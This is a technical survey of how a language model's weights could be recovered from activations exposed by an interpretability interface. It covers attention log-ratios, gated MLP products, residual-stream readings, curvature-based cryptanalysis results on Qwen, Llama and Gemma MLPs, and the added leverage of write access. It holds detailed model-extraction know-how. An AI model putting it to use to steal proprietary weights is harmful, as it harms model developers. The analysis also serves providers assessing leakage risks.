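Weights are harder to recover accurately along directions in which the inputs barely vary. If the inputs extend only 0.01 along a direction and the readings are off by 0.001, the recovered weight along that direction can be off by about 0.1. Carlini and colleagues found about a dozen such directions in the final hidden vectors of GPT-2 Small, and someone recovering weights from the readings would get the weights along them wrong. Because ordinary text hardly uses those directions, a copy with these errors should still behave much like the original on such text.

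### The other linear projections

The same algebra applies to every matrix that multiplies a visible vector. In the table, m is the number of neurons in the layer, and the last column counts tokens whose inputs to the matrix are linearly independent.

| Visible values | Equation | Weights recovered | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| u′_t and p_t | p_t = W_gate u′_t | W_gate | d |
| u′_t and c_t | c_t = W_up u′_t | W_up | d |
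| u_t with q_t, k_t or v_t | q_t = W_Q u_t, and likewise for k_t and v_t | W_Q, W_K or W_V | d |
| r_t and o_t of one head | o_t = W_O r_t | that head's W_O | d_h |
| r_t of all heads, x_t, x′_t | x′_t − x_t = Σ_heads W_O r_t | every head's W_O | number of heads × d_h |
| a_t, x′_t, x″_t | x″_t − x′_t = W_down a_t | W_down | m |

All the queries, keys and values in a layer come from the same input u_t, so the same d tokens can be used for every head. In some models, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which leaves fewer matrices to find. If the interface shows queries and keys after the model has rotated them by position, the reader can undo the rotation, because the angle depends only on the position.

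These readings reveal the stored matrices themselves, because a head's queries, keys and values change whenever its internal basis does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) illustrates this dependence with KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. Two models that compute the same function can have different angles between their keys, so KeyDiff can discard the keys of different tokens in each.

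A head's output matrix W_O takes the fewest tokens to recover, because its input r_t has only d_h entries. For example, if a head has width d_h = 1 and the reader sees r_t = 4 and o_t = (4, 8), dividing gives W_O = (1, 2) from a single token. If an implementation never computes the separate outputs o_t, the reader can use the total that attention adds to the residual stream and solve for all the heads' output matrices together.

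Hiding r_t and the values does not help much if the pattern and the head's output remain visible. The reader can use the pattern to average the inputs, and the output is linear in that average:

```
o_t = W_O W_V (Σ_{j≤t} A_tj u_j)
```

This gives the product W_O W_V, which is all the model uses. The separate matrices W_O and W_V are determined only up to an invertible d_h × d_h matrix.

Recovering W_down takes more tokens than recovering any other matrix in the block, because its input has m entries and m is usually several times d. The activations also have to span all m dimensions. If a neuron's activation is zero on every token, its column of W_down can't be recovered. With smooth nonlinear functions, an inactive neuron's activation is small but seldom exactly zero, so its column can be estimated, but inaccurately.

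### Attention patterns

The softmax turns a token's attention scores into fractions, called its attention pattern, but hides very little about the scores. Refael and colleagues list the softmax among the functions an attacker can invert, which is almost right. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains that adding the same constant to all of a token's scores leaves its pattern unchanged, so the pattern determines the differences between scores but not their overall level.

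Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two entries recovers such a difference:

```
ln(A_tj / A_ti) = s_tj − s_ti = u_tᵀ M (u_j − u_i)        M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_h
```

The vectors u_t, u_j and u_i are known, so this equation is linear in the d² entries of M. In a model of width 1, M is a single number. Suppose the inputs on two successive tokens are 1 and 2, and the second token's attention pattern is 0.27 on the first token and 0.73 on itself. The logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, and the right-hand side is 2 × M × (2 − 1), so M is about 0.5.

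One long text can be enough to recover M for a model without rotary encoding. From position d + 1 onwards, each token attends to at least d + 1 tokens, whose input differences normally span all d dimensions, so its attention pattern determines the whole vector u_tᵀM. The patterns of d such tokens with independent inputs determine M, so the text needs 2d tokens in total. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same log-ratios to recover M in networks built only from attention layers. Rounding limits this in practice, because an entry that the interface rounds to zero has no logarithm and gives only an upper bound on the score.

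M determines the head's pattern on any input, but leaves the usual d_h² numbers in W_Q and W_K undetermined. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points out that these numbers are a smaller share of the head's query and key weights when the head is narrower. In the smallest GPT-2, the share is about 4%.

Rotary position encoding, the rotation of queries and keys that most current open models use, complicates the equation, because it makes the score depend on how far apart the two tokens are. Instead of one matrix M there is a family of them, with a rotation R(τ) between the query and key weights:

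```
M_τ = W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K / √d_h        ln(A_tj / A_ti) = u_tᵀ (M_{t−j} u_j − M_{t−i} u_i)
```

The equation is still linear, but tokens at different distances now involve different unknown matrices. A reader could use only distances 1 and 2 and solve for M_1 and M_2. Each token then supplies one equation in 2d² unknowns, so this takes at least 2d² tokens instead of 2d. Fitting W_Q and W_K directly involves far fewer unknowns but is not a linear problem.

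The rotations take extra work to handle, but they bring the recovered weights closer to the stored ones because they leave less freedom between W_Q and W_K. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that each pair of coordinates can only turn by one angle and stretch by one factor. For a head of width 128, this cuts the undetermined numbers from 16,384 to 128. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the simplest change still possible: multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant. The rotations don't reduce the freedom between W_V and W_O, because none is applied between them.

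### The product inside a gated MLP

The linear method fails for the neuron activations of a gated MLP because each activation is a product, φ(p) × c, and the reading does not reveal the two factors. An activation of 6, for example, could be 2 × 3 or 1 × 6. Each token still gives one equation per neuron, but the equation now has 2d unknowns (the neuron's rows of W_gate and W_up) and is not linear in them, so least squares cannot solve it directly.

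This protection disappears if the interface also shows the gate pre-activation p. Since φ is public, the reader can compute φ(p) and divide the activation by it to get c. The reader can then solve the linear equations in the table for both matrices.

Even the products alone probably determine the weights in principle. Most gated models use SiLU for φ, which multiplies p by 1/(1 + e^(−p)). *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that the gate weights can't be rescaled freely with this function, because doubling p does not double φ(p). Rescaling W_up against W_down would visibly change the activation. No obvious change to a neuron's two rows leaves every activation the same. The reader would have to search for the 2d numbers in those rows by gradual improvement, as in training. Each neuron is a small separate problem, but the search might settle on a wrong answer.

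Write access separates the two branches exactly. Suppose a researcher runs the MLP once with its input u′ and once with −u′. Both p and c change sign, and for SiLU the ratio of the two activations has a simple form in models without biases:

```
a(u′) / a(−u′) = e^p
```

If p is 1.1 and c is 2, the activations are 1.65 and 0.55. The researcher takes the logarithm of their ratio, 3, to get p = 1.1, then divides 1.65 by φ(1.1), which is about 0.825, to get c = 2. The researcher could also do this with permission to write only to the stream, because RMSNorm turns −x′ into −u′.

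Older models such as GPT-2 have no gate, so each activation is φ(p) for a single pre-activation p. GPT-2 uses GELU, which, like SiLU, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so two values of p can give the same negative activation. SiLU, for example, gives about −0.269 at both −1 and −1.6. But a positive activation can come from only one value of p, so the reader can keep the tokens on which a neuron's activation is positive, undo φ on those, and solve the linear equations as before. Each neuron then needs its own set of d suitable tokens.

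### Showing only part of a layer

An interface could show a layer's pre-activations but withhold both its input and the residual stream. The readings then have the same form as the logits in the attack on the unembedding matrix:

```
P = W_gate U′        compare        Z = W_U E
```

Logits and neuron readings both come from a tall secret matrix multiplying vectors that the attacker never sees. Carlini and colleagues' lemmas don't depend on anything specific to logits, so they also apply to neuron readings. An attacker who sees more than d neurons, where d is the model's hidden dimension, can therefore find d from the readings and then recover W_gate up to an unknown d × d change of basis.

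The readings alone don't determine the toy layer's weights. Without the inputs, a reader has only the two sets of readings, (2, −1, 0.5) and (5, 0, 0.5). They might guess that the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), which would make the neurons' weights (2, 5), (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). These weights are wrong, but they fit every reading the layer could produce. For example, a third token with true input (0, 1) gives 3, 1 and 0, which is the second set of readings minus the first, so the wrong weights give the same readings for an input of (−1, 1). The reader could work out the true weights after seeing the true inputs on just two tokens, or on d tokens in a real layer.

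The rank argument fails if the interface shows d neurons or fewer, because their readings then fill all the space available to them. It also fails, for the same reason, for the queries of a single head, and for all the queries in a layer if the heads' widths add up to d, as they often do. But showing queries, keys and values together leaks more than showing any one of them alone. All three come from the same input and together have more than d entries, so the argument works again and gives all three matrices in one shared unknown basis.

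If the interface shows a few neurons or heads along with their inputs, it directly leaks only the weights of those neurons or heads. A neuron's equation contains only that neuron's row of W_gate, so ten neurons expose ten rows. Likewise, a head's equations contain only that head's query, key and value matrices.

The output weights of those few components are harder to read, because the residual stream contains only the sum of all contributions. A reader could estimate a visible neuron's column of W_down by comparing its activation with changes in the stream. But hidden neurons contribute to the same changes, and if their activations are correlated with the visible neuron's, the estimate will be biased no matter how many tokens are used.

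A policy that lets researchers patch a component and read the stream afterwards also exposes the component's output weights. If a researcher sets one neuron to 0, repeats the run with the neuron at 1, and subtracts the two readings of x″_t, the difference is exactly that neuron's column of W_down, because nothing else in the layer has changed. For a head, setting one entry of r_t at a time gives W_O column by column in d_h + 1 runs.

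Refael and colleagues considered a case in which an outsider holds nearly all of a weight matrix. A server splits the matrix by singular value decomposition, keeps only the component with the largest singular value secret, and gives the outsider the rest. The outsider can then solve for the missing component using linear equations from a small number of queries. The researchers' design therefore requires the server to keep more than one component secret and masks the values it sends with random numbers.

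### One more input than the widest layer

The closest published theorem, from Sarangi and colleagues, concerns fully connected networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function. They wanted to predict a network's properties, such as its test accuracy, from its responses to a set of inputs called probes. This led them to ask how many probes are needed to determine the network itself.

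When only outputs are visible, their Theorem 1 shows that almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes distinguishes every pair of q-parameter networks that compute different functions. The theorem applies to analytic networks, whose functions equal their own Taylor series near every point. The factor of two arises because two networks have 2q parameters between them.

If every hidden activation is visible, Theorem 2 requires only one more probe than the width of the widest layer. It also identifies the weights, whereas Theorem 1 identifies only the function. One network in the paper's experiments has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. It has 33 weights and biases, so Theorem 1 requires 67 probes, while Theorem 2 requires five.

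The proof includes an algorithm that works much like the toy example. At each layer it undoes the nonlinear function, appends a 1 to each input vector for the bias, and solves the linear equations. The theorem therefore requires a function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. The function also must not be a polynomial. If it were φ(x) = x and the network had one input, the hidden vectors would all lie on a line, however wide the layer, and there would be too few independent equations to solve for the next layer's weights. Tanh and sigmoid meet both conditions. The theorem allows exceptions, but random weights or random probes have zero probability of producing one.

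Neither number of probes can be much lower in general. For a tanh network with one hidden layer of m neurons, Sarangi and colleagues show that m probes leave almost every such network undetermined, even when all the activations are visible. The output neuron has m weights and a bias, and m equations cannot determine m + 1 numbers. For the case where only outputs are visible, they construct sine networks for which a whole region of possible sets of 2q − 2 probes fails to determine the network.

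Comparing 67 probes with five exaggerates the difference in information, because each of the five returns nine numbers (four from each hidden layer and one output), or 45 in total. The difference in computation is more important, because Theorem 1 provides no practical method for finding the network, whereas hidden activations reduce the problem to linear equations.

The paper's experiments fit this explanation. Sarangi and colleagues trained copies of small networks on either the final outputs or every layer's activations. For the 33-parameter tanh network, training on activations gave an essentially exact copy once there were enough probes. The copy trained on outputs improved slowly and kept a much larger error. The contrast was sharper for a ReLU network of similar size that computed a sawtooth-like function. Training on activations reproduced the function almost exactly, but training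 on outputs failed to reproduce it.

Neither theorem covers ReLU networks. A ReLU network can have a narrow bump that fits between any finite set of probes, so no finite set of outputs can identify every such network. Sarangi and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that a network agreeing with the target on enough random probes is probably close to it on average. Ignoring constants, their bound for outputs is their bound for hidden activations times the number of layers.

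Language models do not meet the conditions of Theorem 2. Their MLPs are often gated, SiLU and GELU are not reversible, and attention and normalisation come between the MLPs. But component-level access makes some of these conditions unnecessary. A reader who sees pre-activations has no nonlinear function to undo, and a reader who sees the inputs to a matrix can check whether they span enough directions. Language models need this check because the theorem guarantees enough directions only for almost all fully connected networks of its kind.

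### No demonstration on a language model yet

No published work appears to have recovered a language model's head or neuron weights from its activations. Sarangi and colleagues tested only tiny networks and suggested language models for future work. *JudgeStealer* (2026) surveys attacks that extract parts of models, and its example for transformer language models is still the unembedding matrix.

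Theorists have begun to study how to recover attention weights from outputs alone. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a simplified setting and say their results have no immediate implications. Kim and Kim (2026) extend this work to several heads in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*.

In the closest attack on a full-size model, the attacker starts with a large advantage, already having every weight in shuffled form. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) studies models that run on a customer's own hardware. The developer shuffles the weights and keeps the secret order in a protected part of the processor. This part also adds random-looking noise to certain activations before passing them to the graphics chip. To save time, it builds all its noise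 from a small fixed set of vectors, so the noise stays within a few directions. The researchers identified those directions from repeated observations and used them to recover the secret order. This took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, and they report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. The attack shows that linear algebra on a large model's activations can be fast and practical, but finding the order of the weights is a different task from solving for the weights themselves.

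The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could treat an open model's weights as secret, record one layer's activations with an existing library, solve for the matrices and compare them with the real ones. The algebra guarantees that this works with exact numbers and independent inputs. The experiment would show how accurate the recovered weights are when the interface rounds its readings and the inputs come from ordinary text.

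## How much can be recovered from the residual stream alone?

Readings of the residual stream reveal the first and last weight matrices almost immediately. The attention and MLP weights in between are harder to recover because the stream shows only the total output of each sublayer. Researchers have recovered such weights in experiments on isolated layers, but no one appears to have published a method that recovers them for a complete language model from its residual stream.

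### The first and last matrices

Before the first layer, the stream holds the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up in its embedding matrix. Anyone who can read the stream can recover the whole matrix by sending every vocabulary token once and copying the stream, without solving any equations. For LLaMA 7B, sending 32,000 tokens recovers 131 million weights, about 2% of the model. The share is larger in small models, such as the smallest GPT-2, where it is about 31%.

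GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position, so its first residual-stream reading is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, both secret. Sending the same token at two positions and subtracting the readings gives the difference between the two position vectors. The readings determine the token and position vectors only up to one fixed vector, which could be added to every token vector and subtracted from every position vector without changing the first layer's input. Models with rotary encoding add no position vector to the embedding.

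Standard software such as Hugging Face's Transformers library can already return these values as a list of hidden states. According to the implementation notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the list for Qwen2 and Llama models starts with the embedding output, the middle entries are the raw stream after each block, and the last entry is the final vector after the final normalisation. A provider that offered this list for a closed model would expose its embedding and unembedding matrices.

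An attacker who can see the final normalised residual vectors and their logits can recover the unembedding matrix W_U by least squares, without the unknown change of basis that remains when an attack uses only the model's outputs. If the interface exposes the residual stream before the final normalisation, the attacker recovers W_U multiplied by the normalisation gains.

Limiting the number of logprobs protects W_U less once the final vector is visible, because the only unknowns are then the rows of W_U, which are the same for every prompt. Subtracting one returned logprob from another gives a linear equation in the difference between the two tokens' rows. An attacker could solve for the rows of common tokens first, while tokens that never reach the top 20 would stay hidden. Sampled text alone also leaks W_U, but slowly. Each token is drawn with probabilities that depend on W_U and a known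 vector, so W_U can be fitted by logistic regression, where any local optimum is also a global one. Both methods leave one vector undetermined, because adding the same vector to every row of W_U changes all the logits by the same amount.

### Why the layers between are harder

Subtracting neighbouring readings of the stream gives the total output of an MLP. That total is a sum over neurons:

```
x″_t − x′_t = Σ_i  w_down,i × φ(w_gate,i · u′_t) × (w_up,i · u′_t)
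```

Here w_gate,i and w_up,i are neuron i's rows of W_gate and W_up, and w_down,i is its column of W_down. The reader knows the left side and, apart from the gains, the input u′_t. If an MLP with two neurons adds 5 to one entry of the stream, that sum alone doesn't show whether the neurons contributed 2 and 3 or 6 and −1.

A gated MLP with m neurons has 3dm weights and each token supplies d equations, so 3m tokens supply as many equations as there are unknowns. The equations are hard to solve because they are nonlinear and every neuron appears in each of them. The MLP in one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 3,072 neurons and 9.4 million weights, which the reader would have to find together.

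Imitating the MLP is easier than finding its weights. A reader can train a new MLP on the observed inputs and outputs. Dunefsky and colleagues study something similar in interpretability research, called transcoders, which are wide, sparse replacements for an MLP, trained to reproduce its output from its input. Transcoders approximate the original MLP with different neurons, so matching its outputs is no evidence of matching its weights.

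Attention has the same problem, since the stream shows only the sum of the heads' outputs. There is one exception. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so every head's pattern there is exactly 1 and the softmax has no effect:

```
x′_1 − x_1 = (Σ_heads W_O W_V) u_1
```

This equation is linear, so readings from d texts whose first tokens give independent inputs determine the d × d matrix in brackets. That matrix is the sum of all the heads' value and output products, and it does not show each head's contribution. Many models begin every text with the same start marker, and an interface that always inserts it reduces this leak to one equation per entry.

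Some interfaces expose even less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats attention and the MLP in each layer as one function and adds its result to the stream. The Hugging Face list gives that sum for most layers. Without the intermediate reading x′_t, the reader must also separate the attention sublayer from the MLP.

### Attention layers from their summed outputs

The main theoretical result for attention comes from Sarangi and colleagues. They consider a stack of attention layers and an observer who sees each layer's complete output but no individual heads, patterns or values, which corresponds to residual-only access. Each probe is a whole sequence of input vectors.

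Their method for one layer with one head shows why the problem is solvable. Take a model of width 1 in which the product W_O W_V is the number 3. A single-token probe with input 1 reveals this product, because the token attends only to itself and the output is 3. The next probe has two tokens with inputs 0 and 1. The output at the second token is 2.19, so the attention weights on 0 and 3 must be 0.27 and 0.73. The log-ratio method from the previous section then gives 1 for M, the number that produces the scores. In a model of width d, the method needs d single-token probes and one probe of d + 1 tokens, provided W_O W_V has full rank.

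When a layer has several heads, the single-token probes give only the sum of the products, as at the first position of a text. The theorem covers this case with d(2h + 1) + 1 probes, where h is the largest number of heads in any layer. Most of the probes are single tokens and triples, and the others have 1 + d/h tokens each. In the proof, the outputs leave at most countably many candidate layers, and one last triple then rules out every candidate that computes a different function. For almost every stack, the probes therefore determine what each layer computes on sequences of any length, but not the stored query, key, value and output matrices.

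For a 12-layer attention-only stack with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the formula gives 19,201 probes. The general bound for an observer who sees only the stack's final output is about 54 million.

Neither number measures how long the computation would take. For a layer with several heads, the published algorithm relies on a nonlinear solver to find any set of weights that reproduces the layer's recorded outputs. Sarangi and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that the solver converges, or that weights fitting the recorded outputs almost perfectly will closely match the true layer's outputs on new inputs.

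The theorem's layers also leave out MLPs, normalisation, residual connections and the rule that tokens attend only to earlier positions. Omitting the residual connection is harmless, since someone reading the activations can subtract it. Omitting normalisation matters more because normalisation restricts the inputs to vectors of a fixed length, whereas the proof assumes inputs can vary freely. The missing MLPs are the largest gap, as they hold most of the weights in a typical language model.

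The group tried to copy a random two-layer stack of width 4 with two heads per layer. Fitting each layer to its own inputs and outputs gave an essentially exact copy from nine probes, fewer than the 21 in the theorem. Fitting the whole stack to its final outputs, with only the intermediate result between the two layers hidden, took about 31. A count of equations and unknowns suggests that about seven probes could have been enough in the first case and about ten in the second, so most of the gap between 9 and 31 probably came from the difficulty of the search rather than from missing information.

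### Procedures that need only one number per query

Two other 2026 papers replace the nonlinear solver with explicit procedures, although their observer sees only one number, computed at the last token. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra and colleagues recover one head with d single-token queries and d² two-token queries. With two tokens, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, which the observer can invert to get a linear equation. If the head's width r is much smaller than d, a method from compressed sensing cuts the number of queries from order d² to order rd. For a head of width 128 in a model of width 4,096, this reduces the number of queries by a factor of 32, ignoring constants.

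Inverting the sigmoid is unreliable when one token gets nearly all the attention. Weights of 0.998 and 0.999 are almost equal but correspond to score differences of 6.2 and 6.9. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by scaling their inputs so that the weights stay between about 0.38 and 0.62, where small errors in the output cause only small errors in the scores.

The paper also shows that outputs do not always determine the heads. If two heads have identical patterns, the model's output depends only on the sum of what they contribute, and the sum can be split between them in any way. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim handle this by merging such heads and recovering the merged set. Their observer sends one altered token followed by m copies of another token and watches how the output changes as m grows:

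```
R(m) = Σ_heads  c r / (m + r)
```

R(m) is the output with m copies minus the output with one copy. Each head has its own r, which depends on how strongly it attends to the altered token, and its own c, which depends on the values. Because each head's share shrinks at its own rate as copies are added, 2H values of m are enough to separate H heads. Further queries match the heads across different input directions. This takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries in total, or 524,273 for eight heads at width 128.

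The procedure is exact in theory but extremely sensitive to rounding. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, it recovered every head in every test. With double-precision outputs, which have about 16 digits, it succeeded in 99 of 100 tests for two heads at width 3, but in only one of 100 for four heads and in none for eight. Model interfaces often return 16-bit values with two or three significant digits. Rotary encoding would also break the method in its current form, because copies of a token at different distances would no longer receive the same score.

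The failures in double precision show that a formula that separates the heads exactly can be useless on rounded readings. They don't prove that the stream is safe, because a reader of the stream sees d numbers at every position and so has far more information than this observer.

### From kinks to curvature

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) comes closest to recovering a modern MLP from its summed output. Shi and Fu treat one gated MLP as a black box, choosing its input vector and reading its output vector. Their method continues a line of attacks that began with ReLU networks.

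A ReLU neuron switches on abruptly, which leaves a kink in the output. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) and the network multiplies the result by 3. The neuron contributes nothing on one side of the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 4. Crossing the line to the other side changes the output's slope by (6, −3), which is 3 times the neuron's weights. An attacker who finds the kink and measures the slope on both sides learns the weights up to a constant factor. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can work on the second.

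Shi and Fu trace the development of this method. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used it in 2020 on fully connected networks of the size used to recognise handwritten digits. The slow step was finding each neuron's sign, which took exponential time until 2024, when Canales-Martínez and colleagues reduced it to polynomial time and extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters. Others have since adapted the attack to interfaces that return only a label. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses the kinks of neurons in the next layer to recover weights that the attacker cannot recover from a neuron's own kink.

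SiLU and GELU are smooth, so they have no kinks to find. They do curve, and the curvature also depends on the weights. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, use this to attack ungated MLPs. They measure the output's second derivatives, which describe how its slope changes as the input moves. For a neuron with weights (2, 3), the table of second derivatives is always a multiple of

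```
(2, 3) × (2, 3)  =   4  6
                     6  9
```

Changing the input only rescales each neuron's table. Every measurement is therefore a mixture of the same m tables in different proportions, and a numerical search can find those tables from the measurements. They give each neuron's direction but not its sign, since (2, 3) and (−2, −3) produce the same table.

Hasan and Vassilev tested this on small image-classifying transformers. With 8,193 queries to one MLP of input width 64, the average cosine between recovered and true directions was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. They then kept these directions fixed and fitted the other weights, and the resulting classifiers agreed with the originals on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise to them spoiled the recovery, but taking larger steps between queries brought the average cosine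 back above 0.9.

A gate complicates the curvature. Each neuron now adds one table from its gate row alone and another that mixes the gate row with the row of W_up. Shi and Fu estimate the second derivatives from four queries at a time:

```
H_ab ≈ [f(x + h e_a + h e_b) − f(x + h e_a − h e_b)
        − f(x − h e_a + h e_b) + f(x − h e_a − h e_b)] / 4h²
```

The vectors e_a and e_b have a 1 in entries a and b respectively and zeros elsewhere, and h is a small step. The method then searches for tables that come from a single vector, like the one above. These tables give the gate directions.

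To find the other weights, Shi and Fu take half the sum and half the difference of the outputs at x and −x. Both quantities add up across neurons, so they can be used when only a sum over thousands of neurons is visible, unlike the ratio of a neuron's activations used in the previous section. In the earlier example, a neuron with p = 1.1 and c = 2 had activations of 1.65 and 0.55 at opposite inputs. Half their sum is 1.1, which equals pc/2, and half their difference is 0.55, which equals (pc/2) × tanh(p/2).

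Reversing the gate row's sign changes the half-sum's sign but not the half-difference. The method therefore fits the half-differences first, to find the length of each gate row and the product of the neuron's other weights. Once these are known, the half-sums are linear in the unknown signs, so least squares finds all the signs together.

Finding the gate row's length requires inputs of different sizes. Doubling the gate row's length and making the other weights a quarter as large barely changes the half-difference for small inputs, but halves it for large ones. Shi and Fu used random inputs with entries of typical size 0.04 for the small-input measurement, 30 for the large-input measurement, and about 4 for the curvature.

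### Results on Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Shi and Fu tested the method on MLPs from six open models. The first three rows of the table show results in 64-bit arithmetic, and the other four show results at the lower precision of ordinary inference. The error is the size of the difference between the copy's output and the true output on random inputs, relative to the size of the true output.

| MLP | Arithmetic | Input entries varied | Neurons | Median error |
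|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 64-bit | all 1,024 | 3,072 | below 0.001% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 64-bit | 256 of 2,048 | 8,192 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 64-bit | all 1,152 | 6,912 | 0.5% |
| T5-v1.1-small, one layer | 32-bit | 192 | 1,024 | 0.3% |
| AMD-Llama-135M, one layer | TF32 | 192 | 2,048 | 0.9% |
| Kshana-170M, one layer | FP16 | 192 | 1,536 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | BF16 | 192 | 3,072 | 4.6% |

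In the high-precision results, the Qwen copies covered only 128 of the 1,024 output entries, but between 84% and 97% of the weights in each recovered matrix were within one rounding step of the stored values. The Gemma copy covered every input and output. About 60% of its larger weights matched the stored values exactly, and about 90% were within one rounding step.

Low precision makes recovery less accurate because second derivatives magnify rounding errors. With a step of 0.003, the formula above can multiply an error in the readings by about 110,000. Larger steps magnify errors less but average the curvature over a wider interval. None of the four lower-precision runs reproduced all the stored weights. In the BF16 run on Qwen, only 2% of the weights matched exactly, and the worst gate direction had a cosine of 0.05 with the true one, which is almost no match. BF16 is a common format for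 running large models, so this row is the most relevant to a real interface.

Rounding only the outputs, while computing everything else in 64 bits, hurt recovery less. The median error for a Qwen layer was 0.8% with 32-bit outputs, 1.9% with FP16 and 8.0% with BF16. The BF16 figure came from a relaxed version of the search, which found 2,975 candidates for the 3,072 gate directions.

Shi and Fu also had advantages that an outsider might lack. They gave the method the MLP's dimensions and nonlinear function. Most importantly, they sent vectors directly to the MLP. They state that this is not an attack on a complete model, because users of a text interface cannot choose an MLP's input or read its output. They ran the method once per target and did not test whether a language model still works with a recovered MLP in place of the original.

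### What write access would add

A researcher with write access to the stream could set it directly, which a text interface doesn't allow. They could set the stream before an MLP to a chosen x′, read x″ after it, and subtract x′ from x″ to get the MLP's output. The analysis below follows from the formulas for the block, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

The obstacle is that RMSNorm rescales x′ to u′ before the MLP receives it, which removes the length of the vector the researcher writes. Writing (1, 2) or (10, 20) therefore gives the MLP the same input. The researcher can still choose any direction and reverse it, which is enough to compute the half-sums and half-differences. But the entries of the normalised vector always have a typical size of 1 before the gains are applied, while Shi and Fu's method uses sizes from 0.04 to 30.

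Short inputs are still possible, thanks to the small constant ε that normalisation layers add to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, a vector whose entries have typical size r comes out with size

```
r / √(r² + ε)
```

When ε is 10⁻⁶, a common choice, writing entries of about 0.00004 gives normalised entries of about 0.04. A provider could block this by rejecting vectors with unusually small norms.

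Normalisation caps the length of the input vector, but a researcher who has found a neuron's gate direction can still give that neuron a large pre-activation. At width 1,024, a normalised vector has length √1,024 = 32, so pointing it along the gate direction produces the same pre-activation as a typical random input of size 32, close to the 30 that Shi and Fu used. However, each such input tests one neuron instead of all of them at once.

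Measuring the curvature would need more rework. Normalisation adds curvature of its own, which the researcher has to account for. It also removes from each measurement the direction that changes only the input's length, and this direction differs between starting points. The tables of second derivatives would therefore no longer be mixtures of exactly the same components. The researcher could correct for this or fit the weights directly to the outputs, but either would be a new method whose reliability nobody has measured.

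Write access also reduces rounding errors. BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. If an entry of the stream is 100 and the MLP adds 0.6, the sum is stored as 100.5, and subtracting 100 gives 0.5 instead of 0.6. If a researcher divides the vector by 1,000 before writing it, the MLP receives almost exactly the same input and still adds about 0.6, but the entry is now 0.1. The sum is then about 0.7, which BF16 stores with an error below 0.002. Someone with only read access must work with the stream as text produces it.

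The number of queries would not be much of an obstacle either. Shi and Fu used 9.9 million to 28.5 million queries per MLP in their main Qwen experiments, and estimated that these would take 27 hours to 33 days if each were a separate call. But an MLP processes every position separately, so a researcher who can write at all positions can put a different query at each. With a text of 10,000 tokens, 28.5 million queries would take 2,850 runs of the model.

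Recovery is harder for some architectures than for others. Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output again before adding it to the stream, which hides the output's length. Shi and Fu tested Gemma's MLP without that step, so their result would not apply directly to a model that includes it.

With write access, the start marker no longer protects the attention weights. The researcher can overwrite the first position with d independent vectors in turn and solve for the sum of the heads' value-output products in every layer. Writing at several positions also lets the researcher use the short, chosen sequences that the attention papers rely on, although the limit on length and the effect of rotary encoding still apply.

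### One layer or all of them

A single reading of the residual stream in the middle of a model shows the combined result of the token embeddings and every layer before that point, so it can't isolate any one layer. Readings immediately before and after a sublayer isolate that sublayer. In Llama 3.3 70B, each of the 80 layers holds about 1.2% of the weights, so even a perfect attack on one layer would leave nearly all of the model unknown.

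Many experiments need only some of the layers. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models represent a conversation partner's expertise, read the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B through NNsight and NDIF at every fourth layer. An attacker with only these readings would have to fit four attention sublayers and four MLPs together. In Sarangi and colleagues' toy stack, hiding the intermediate result between just two attention layers raised the number of probes from 9 to 31. Nobody has measured how the difficulty grows in real models, but skipping layers should make recovery considerably harder for someone who can only read activations.

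If the interface shows the stream between all sublayers, the attacker can recover each sublayer separately and in parallel. The older ReLU attacks had to recover a network from the first layer onward, so a mistake in one layer corrupted the inputs to the next. Here the attacker sees every sublayer's true input, so a poor copy of layer 5 doesn't affect the recovery of layer 6. The errors still add up when someone runs the copies together as one model. A 4.6% error in a single MLP may be tolerable, but nobody has tested the effect of such errors in every layer.

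For these middle layers, whether someone can write activations or only read them matters at least as much as the number of layers. With read access alone, they are limited to the inputs that text happens to produce, and the known options are to train an imitation or run a nonlinear search that may not find the true weights. Write access also lets them supply opposite inputs, tiny steps and well-chosen directions, which the most successful published methods use.

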